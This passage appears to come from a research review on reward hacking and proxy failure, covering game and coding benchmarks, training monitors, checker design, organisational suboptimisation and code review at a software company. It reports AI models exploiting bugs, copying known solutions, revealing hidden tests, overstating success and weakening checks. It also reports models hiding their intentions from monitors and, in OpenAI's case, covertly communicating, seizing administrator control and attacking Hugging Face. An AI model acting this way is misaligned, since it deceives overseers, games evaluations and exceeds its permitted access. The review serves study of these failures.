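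In some of the recorded reasoning, a model restates the rules of the game, notices the bug and decides to exploit it. This is different from failing to work out a harmful consequence, and more time to think about consequences would probably not have stopped it. Telling models to play fairly and avoid hacks reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. In some runs a model may have opened the solution file out of curiosity, since the standard instructions did not forbid it, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that intent is sometimes impossible to establish. But when three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again, which is harder to explain by curiosity.

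Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that use software tools. According to Rogero's review for MIRI, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Thaman found that models which do not hack on standard tasks may do so on harder variants. The absence of hacking on ordinary tasks is therefore only weak evidence that a model will not hack on hard ones. In 72% of the episodes with hacking, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

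Difficulty can also be a sign of bad tests. The Qwen team found that unclear instructions, or tests that did not match the instructions, were much more common among programming tasks that one of its models had never solved than among easy tasks. Some of these flawed tasks may have no honest solution that passes. If a study finds more hacking on tasks that models rarely solve, broken tests, rather than the amount of thinking the tasks require, may explain part of the effect. Roth and colleagues avoid this problem by using games with clear rules.

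### Changing what the checks cover

*The Verification Horizon* describes four kinds of reward, each for a different kind of programming work.

| Work | Checker | Problem that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | A test suite | Agents passed by looking up an existing fix |
| Building web pages | A model that reads the code and looks at screenshots | Agents wrote longer and longer code, which raised the score |
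| Helping engineers with their daily work | The engineers' own replies | Over three quarters of replies were neither positive nor negative |
| Writing a whole program from a description | An agent that examines and tests the program | The checker sometimes repaired the program before grading it |

The most informative experiment concerns software repair. The test suite checks only the finished program, so it cannot distinguish an agent that found the fault from one that copied the published fix. The Qwen team added a monitor that reviews all the agent's actions and lowers the reward for suspicious shortcuts. After each training period, a reviewing agent searched the records for new shortcuts, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three benchmarks.

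| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. That model's pass rate could stay high late in training even as the share of honest passes dropped sharply. This pattern resembles the rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' curves, but it appeared in ordinary training rather than an artificial set-up, and in only one model.

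The figures probably overstate the monitor's success. The monitor used in training was also used to classify passes as honest, so any shortcut it missed counts as an honest pass. The 20-point gain is also not purely a gain in skill. Without the monitor, the model may have looked up answers to some tasks it could have solved itself, and these counted against it.

For web pages, the team replaced the checker with one that opens the page in a browser, clicks and types according to a plan, and judges what happens. Models trained with it scored higher on new tasks, and their code did not keep growing. The new checker covers behaviour that screenshots leave out, but it also uses more computation, so the experiment changes coverage and computation at once. The checker writes its whole plan in advance because letting a model decide after every click would have taken too much computation and been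 less reliable.

More instructions do not always improve a checker. At first, the agent that grades whole programs often read the code without running it, so the team told it to run tests. The team then told it to test the program as a whole, not to change the code, and to read only the parts it needed. This raised the correlation between its grades and the original tests from 0.49 to 0.60, but a still longer list of rules lowered it to 0.54. Training on programs selected by a checker can also be less effective than training for longer on a larger unchecked set. A model trained on 9,139 programs that the checker had approved scored 23.5 on a test of writing whole programs, compared with 21.6 for the same number of programs picked at random. Training for longer on all 19,050 unchecked programs gave 24.8.

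The Qwen team calls users the most faithful checkers because they know what they wanted. Training on replies from the company's engineers improved results on five benchmarks, from 14.8% to 28.1% in the best case. But users can object only to problems they notice, and someone who asks for a website may never notice that it leaks passwords.

The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models become more capable, so checkers have to improve along with the models they check. The software-repair results make this plausible, since the tests alone became a worse guide as training went on. But the experiment compares a regularly updated monitor with no monitor. A third model, trained with the monitor's first list of shortcuts and no updates, would show how much the updating contributed. The team also cites Rice's theorem, but this adds little support because the theorem applies equally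 to weak and strong models.

Tasks can also be checked before the agent starts work. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) looked for tasks whose tests contradict their descriptions, since an agent can pass such tests only by departing from the description. Their system translates the description and the tests separately into a formal language, and a proof checker then determines whether any program could satisfy both. They compared this system with a model that read the task and gave a verdict, using GPT-5.6 Sol for both methods.

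| Result | SpecGuard | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory tasks: found the contradiction | 57% | 60% |
| Contradictory tasks: reported no contradiction | 8% | 40% |
| Contradictory tasks: inconclusive | 35% | 0% |
| Sound tasks: reported a contradiction | 6% | 2% |

The formal method found slightly fewer contradictions, but it usually returned "inconclusive" where the model wrongly reported no problem. A developer can therefore withhold every inconclusive task from the agent, though how much useful work this would block depends on how many sound tasks also come out inconclusive. Formal proof still requires judgement, because the translation may be wrong. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 60 of the proofs by hand and found that 52 represented the original task faithfully.

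### Choosing which steps to check

Programming agents work in steps, such as opening a file, changing a line or running a test. Zou and colleagues studied at which steps to use computation for checks. At a checked step, the agent proposes several actions instead of one, and a verifier picks which to carry out. The verifier is a language model that predicts how useful each action will be. In a preliminary study on the 500 repair tasks, MiniMax-M2.7 was both agent and verifier, and the agent proposed five actions at each checked step.

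| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Steps that explore the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Steps that make the repair | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Steps that test the repair | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Closing steps | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Checking only the closing steps, when the agent finishes and hands in its work, gave the best result and used the fewest resources of any checking scheme in the table. One reason may be that the agent has little chance to correct a mistake made at the end, so the computation spent on checking is more valuable there because it can prevent a larger loss.

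But the differences in accuracy are too small to support that ranking. The baseline is an average of three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, and every other row is a single run. Checking the closing steps led to about five more solved tasks out of 500 than no checking, and eight more than checking every fifth step. The differences in cost are much clearer, although the figures for selective checking leave out the cost of the model that classified the steps. The table therefore shows that checking everything more than doubled the cost for little or no gain, but not that the closing steps are the best place to check.

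Zou and colleagues then trained a small model to decide when to check. It scores the agent's proposed action and requests alternatives only if the score is low. Checking 3.4% of steps this way raised the share of solved tasks from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 1.09 times the cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions were not in the small model's training data, the share rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. These results are better evidence than the preliminary study because they come from repeated runs and show a gain with both agents. The gains are still modest, and the cost figures exclude running the small model.

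More checking sometimes lowered the success rate. On a subset of 202 tasks, the agent solved 68.5% without checks. It solved 72.3% when one version of the small model checked 0.5% of steps, but only 67.2% when that version checked every step. Zou and colleagues suggest that the small model had learned from clearly different actions, so it struggles to rank the agent's alternatives, which are often nearly identical. An agent that reasons correctly can ignore a worthless check, but this one always takes the action with the highest score, so any unreliable comparison can replace a good action with a worse one.

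The agent's success rate dropped most, to about 70% of tasks, when its instructions said that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked for varied ones. The way it moved from exploring the code to repairing it also changed, and it seems to have spent effort it needed for the task on producing alternatives.

Of the experiments with programming agents described here, this one comes closest to varying only the amount and placement of checking. It measures success by the benchmark's tests, so it can show that checks help an agent pass those tests, but not whether checks prevent harms that the tests leave out.

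### Do more capable models hack more often?

Rogero summarises four studies that disagree about whether more capable models hack more. The software company Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which gives agents tests that contradict the task, found the same general pattern, but with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, found that more capable models hacked less. The evaluation organisation METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way.

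Roth and colleagues' comparison of twelve models shows hardly any relation between capability and hacking. They report how often each model wins without hacking, which is a rough measure of capability. Its correlation with the hack rate is 0.33, or 0.08 without the weakest model. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined good results with low hack rates, while GLM-5.1 won about as often without hacking but had one of the highest hack rates. The measure is doubtful because a model that hacks in the hardest games can win without hacking mainly in the easier ones.

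Part of the disagreement may come from two opposing effects of capability. A more capable model gets stuck less often, so it has fewer occasions to use a shortcut, but it is better at finding one. If a model hacks whenever it is stuck and finds a shortcut, greater capability could make hacking either more or less frequent.

| Model | Gets stuck | Finds a shortcut when stuck | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
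| Weak | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Middling | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Strong | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The middling model hacks more than either the weak or the strong one, so whether capability seems to increase or reduce hacking depends on which two models a study compares. On harder tasks, where the strong model gets stuck 80% of the time, its hack rate rises to 72%. This would fit Thaman's finding that models that seem honest hack on harder variants, although none of these studies tested the explanation directly.

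Models also differ in their training. Developers may reward honest behaviour in one model and accidentally reward hacking in another of equal ability, which could explain why the exceptions are grouped by company. Rogero reports that Thaman found more hacking in models with additional reinforcement learning. A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, also in Rogero's review, avoids comparisons between companies by following a single model, o3, through its training. When the user's wishes conflicted with what the grader would reward, o3 increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed. More training usually makes a model more capable too, so this comparison does not fully separate the effect of training from that of capability.

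Gao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by optimising language models of two sizes against the same reward model. The larger one gained less from the optimisation because it started from better answers, but its true score did not start to fall any sooner. This suggests that size alone need not make overoptimisation worse. However, the models in this experiment only answered questions, so they could not look up solutions or alter the tests.

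Rogero finds clearer evidence that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, using longer sequences of steps. This makes hack rates harder to compare, because a checker may detect simple exploits more reliably than elaborate ones. Roth and colleagues' program detects every shortcut they planted, but it would classify a model as honest if the model found one they had not thought of.

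## Records from organisations and AI systems in use

Company records seldom show which change produced a result, because companies rarely change one thing at a time. A firm that buys faster tools may also hire staff and rewrite its rules in the same months, whereas an experimenter can give an agent more time to search and keep everything else the same. But company records cover conditions that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, such as reviewers with other work to do and managers whose reputations depend on a metric.

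People may miss a fault because they lacked the time to work it out, lacked a fact, or had little reason to look. Asking what would have prevented the fault helps tell these explanations apart, since more time or better data does little for people who have no reason to look.

### Suboptimisation

Operations research uses scientific methods to choose between ways of reaching a goal, such as delivery routes or naval formations. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) complained that its practitioners usually adopted the first plausible criterion that came to mind. The criterion is what the analyst maximises, so it serves as a proxy.

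Charles Hitch and his colleague McKean worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. McKean's *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (1953) explains that analysts need such criteria because they can't consider every alternative, allow for every outside event or follow each option through to its effect on profits. This is close to Simon's list of what a real decision-maker lacks. Large organisations therefore divide the problem, and each department chooses among its own options by its own criterion, which Hitch and McKean called suboptimisation. McKean says it may be "computationally impossible" for department heads to compare their options by the criterion that would suit the whole firm.

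A firm with twelve departments and ten options for each has a trillion possible combinations. If each department scores only its own options, the firm needs 120 evaluations. This finds the best combination if no department's choice affects another's.

McKean's main example is a machinery firm that has to deliver parts to its customers, where the choices do affect each other. If the firm runs its own trucks, it may be able to build its next factory somewhere cheaper, and it can advertise on the sides of the trucks. Those gains appear in other departments' accounts. Suppose, using invented figures, that trucks cost the delivery department $110,000 a year and rail costs $100,000, but trucks save the production department $30,000. The delivery department picks rail, and the firm is $20,000 worse off than with trucks.

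A shortage of computation doesn't explain this mistake very well, since a phone call to the production department might have supplied the missing figure. The delivery department has little reason to call, because the saving would not appear in its own budget. McKean compares this with a factory that burns soft coal and doesn't pay its neighbours' extra laundry bills.

McKean discusses charging for goods and services as one remedy. The US Navy had begun to sell clothing, printing and sea transport to military units instead of providing them free. A unit that pays for printing takes its cost into account without knowing who else needs the press. McKean thought this would work for some goods and not others. Soldiers who buy their own clothes will look after them, but if they had to buy rifles and hand grenades from the same allowance, their choices might serve the army poorly.

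Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, gives an example of a criterion that fails even within its own department. An analyst wants to arrange warships in a screen around a convoy, and judges each arrangement by the probability that it keeps enemy submarines out. The surest way to keep them out is to leave every ship in harbour. If the navy rules that out, the next best option by this criterion is a few extremely dense screens, which may protect too few convoys to move enough shipping across the Atlantic. Hitch recommends distrusting any criterion that needs one constraint after another to stop it from giving absurd results. He still thought that analysts had to cut their problems down to a workable size, and that they could recognise the general features of the larger problem, such as the need to move shipping, without solving it.

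Hitch found the flaw in the submarine criterion without a computer, by asking what would score best. He blamed bad criteria on analysts' belief that thinking about values was unscientific. They therefore concentrated on mathematical models, although in his experience the results depended far more on the criterion. On his account, limited computation is a reason to use local criteria, but bad criteria come mostly from neglect. He based this on his own experience and a few examples rather than a count of cases.

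### Proxy failure in schools, brains and courtship

Hitch and McKean wrote about organisations that employ analysts. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that a single mechanism, which they call proxy failure, operates in neuroscience, economics and ecology. When something rewards or selects by an imperfect proxy for a goal, a pressure can develop that tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal, though they note that the failure is often only partial.

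When authorities judge schools by test scores, teachers may drill pupils for the test. Dopamine helps an animal learn which actions to repeat, and an addictive drug can raise dopamine levels without providing food or anything else the animal needs. Animals often have to choose mates by signals such as a peacock's tail. John and colleagues cite a study of a spider whose males court females with gifts, some of them worthless.

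More time to think would probably do little in any of these cases. A teacher who drills pupils usually knows what they are missing, and a person with an addiction may know what the drug is doing to him. A female spider that can't tell a worthless gift from a good one lacks information. So even if one mechanism produces all three failures, they need different remedies. The theory is also hard to test against records, because a proxy that keeps working well could be under weak pressure.

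In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth uses the term "proxy failure" more narrowly, only for cases where maximising the proxy eventually lowers the true objective. He starts from a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In the model, the world has several valuable features, resources are limited, and the proxy includes only some of the features. They proved that maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because the optimiser could otherwise take resources from that feature to raise the proxy further.

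This need not leave anyone worse off. In Neth's example, the true objective is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20, and neither x nor y can fall below zero. Maximising x gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. Someone who started with 3 of each has lost 1.75, while someone who started with 2 of each has gained 0.25. If y could fall as low as −5, both would end up with a total of about −0.7.

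Neth objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts harm only if the features the proxy leaves out can fall far enough. The theorem's central condition also excludes any true objective with a limit on how bad things can get, although optimising a proxy can cause harm under such objectives too.

In this model, an organisation can protect itself by setting a minimum for whatever its proxy leaves out, without working out exactly how much that is worth. A hospital that minimises waiting times could set a minimum number of nurses per ward. Hitch's warning still applies. One such minimum may be sensible, but a hospital that needs a new one every month probably has the wrong proxy.

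The same record can meet one definition but not the other. A measure can become a worse guide to the goal, as John and colleagues predict, while performance on the goal improves. This seems possible in the best-documented recent case.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

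Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI may not account for all of the increase, because developers chose when to start using it and how much. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are of the size of the increase. Averaged over all the months after adoption, their basic method gives an increase of 42%, while two stricter methods give about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

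The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how useful the extra code was.

Checking changed more than the headline number reveals.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
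| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 a year later, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. People commented on about 65, up from 39, but that was a much smaller share of the total.

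### Do flat revert rates show that the checks still work?

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo merged changes, fell slightly. One might expect developers to revert more of the merged changes if weaker review had let more faults through. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, while all pull requests per developer rose about 1.8 times by the same method.

The revert rate can also stay flat while review gets worse. Suppose ten of every 100 changes are faulty. Reviewers used to catch six, users noticed two of the other four, and the company reverted those two. If reviewers now catch only three, seven faulty changes get through, but the company still reverts only two if users notice only two. Users might miss the other five if automated reviewers catch the obvious faults and leave the subtle ones. The revert rate could also stay flat if developers with AI tools find it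 easier to patch a faulty change than to revert it.

Pull requests that fix bugs grew faster than other pull requests, to about 2.6 times their earlier number per developer. He and his colleagues can't tell whether those fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They looked at what developers submitted in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, and found that bug fixes to the same part of the code base were no more likely than new features. They call this evidence suggestive because they couldn't see which files each change touched.

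The conclusion that quality did not drop suddenly seems right, because many changes that broke the product would probably have led to more reverts. The record can't show whether automated review is sound or is missing faults that take a year to do damage. The company could investigate this by planting 100 known faults, sending half to human reviewers and half to automated ones, and counting how many each group caught.

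Limited human attention is a plausible explanation for the thinner review. The company set no limit on AI use, and monthly spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, so computing power was not scarce. Over the same period, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. But the median reviewer commented on only about three pull requests a month, both before and after. A person can manage more than that, so incentives may also have mattered. The target counted merges, and writing a careful review did not help anyone meet it. But some reviewers who approved changes without comment may have read them closely, and the records don't show how long they spent.

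### Review at other companies and in open source

This company may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. Throughout the period, about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use had a human reviewer other than their author. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.

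*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median project's rate of merging without review was close to zero in every month, for people and AI agents alike. Projects that do skip reviews seem to do so selectively. They merged 69% of agent-written changes to tests without review, compared with 41% of changes that reorganise code and 25% of bug fixes. *3100 Opinions* interprets this as a choice based on perceived risk, which is roughly what the rule for valuing checks recommends. But tests check all later code, so a mistake in one can let faults through for years, and developers may underestimate the loss that reviewing a test would prevent.

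*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by people together with AI were closed without explicit review. Differences in the samples could partly explain this result, as could counting by pull request rather than by project. If 99 projects each review all ten of their pull requests and one project merges 2,000 without review, the median project reviews all of its pull requests, but about two thirds of all pull requests go unreviewed.

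A fast merge is not a reliable sign of carelessness either. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests are merged faster on average than people's, but those from four of the five agents studied also receive more comments. Agents' pull requests may be merged faster because they are narrower in scope and so take less time to assess.

### Passing a test without doing the task

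Benchmarks for AI systems are proxies that developers, customers and researchers use. Rogero describes Cursor's June 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks. Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, and the model classified 63% of the successful attempts as ones where Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The figure depends on the accuracy of those classifications, and Claude might have solved some of those tasks without retrieving the solution.

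If the figure is about right, lack of computation is a poor explanation for why anyone failed to notice the retrieved solutions. Someone who read five randomly chosen successful attempts would have had a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one, provided they could recognise it. The benchmark's score recorded only whether an attempt passed, and people who compare models by score have little reason to read the attempts.

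METR had a different problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same month, because it knew the model had cheated but could not easily correct for it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Rogero, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and on another task extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what Sol could do.

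The treatment of cheating can matter a lot. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, solves 40 honestly, passes 30 by cheating and fails 30.

| How the evaluator treats cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As failure | 40% |
| Leaves those tasks out | 57% |
| As success | 70% |

A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's horizon by the strictest count and within it by the other two. More analysis of the same results would not settle this, because passing a task by cheating gives little evidence of whether the model could have done the work. To find out, the evaluator could close the loophole and run the task again.

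Figures from METR's 2025 work on reward hacking, which Rogero reproduces, are evidence against the idea that a model cheats because it doesn't know what the designer wants. Hacking occurred in 80% of attempts under the original instructions, 95% when the instructions asked for only the methods that the designer probably intended, and 70% when they directly asked the model not to reward hack. Differences of this size might be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

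In other cases the missing information is about the world. Rogero cites a 2018 study of models trained to detect pneumonia in chest scans. The models had learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The researchers needed scans from other places to discover this.

### Problems that came to light by accident

Earlier in 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI traced this to a reward model that was meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality but happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The company had also trained later models on some of the resulting answers, which reinforced the habit. Counting the word "goblin" takes almost no computation, but nobody had a reason to count that word. Developers could avoid having to choose which words to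 count by comparing how often each version of a model uses every word, which also takes little computation.

More serious faults may be too rare for a quick look to find. The research organisation Transluce searched records of real programming sessions for cases where agents overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both and rated nearly 2% of the records as severe. At that rate, a developer would have to examine about 150 randomly chosen sessions to be 95% sure of including at least one severe case. There are too many such records for people to read, so developers often use other AI systems to read them. If developers also use those systems' verdicts to train a model, the model can learn to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and go on hacking.

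Rogero's review includes a record from OpenAI, whose models exploited an internal system for managing software for over two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company removed the models' access, repaired the weaknesses they had used and continued the training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and shortly afterwards they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

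Any of the three explanations could fit the two months before the crash, since Rogero's account doesn't establish what OpenAI recorded or who was supposed to read it. When OpenAI decided to continue after the crash, it knew that its models had coordinated and had taken control of a system they were not meant to control, which was strong evidence of danger. It may have judged the repairs sufficient, or been reluctant to interrupt valuable training, but the record doesn't show which.
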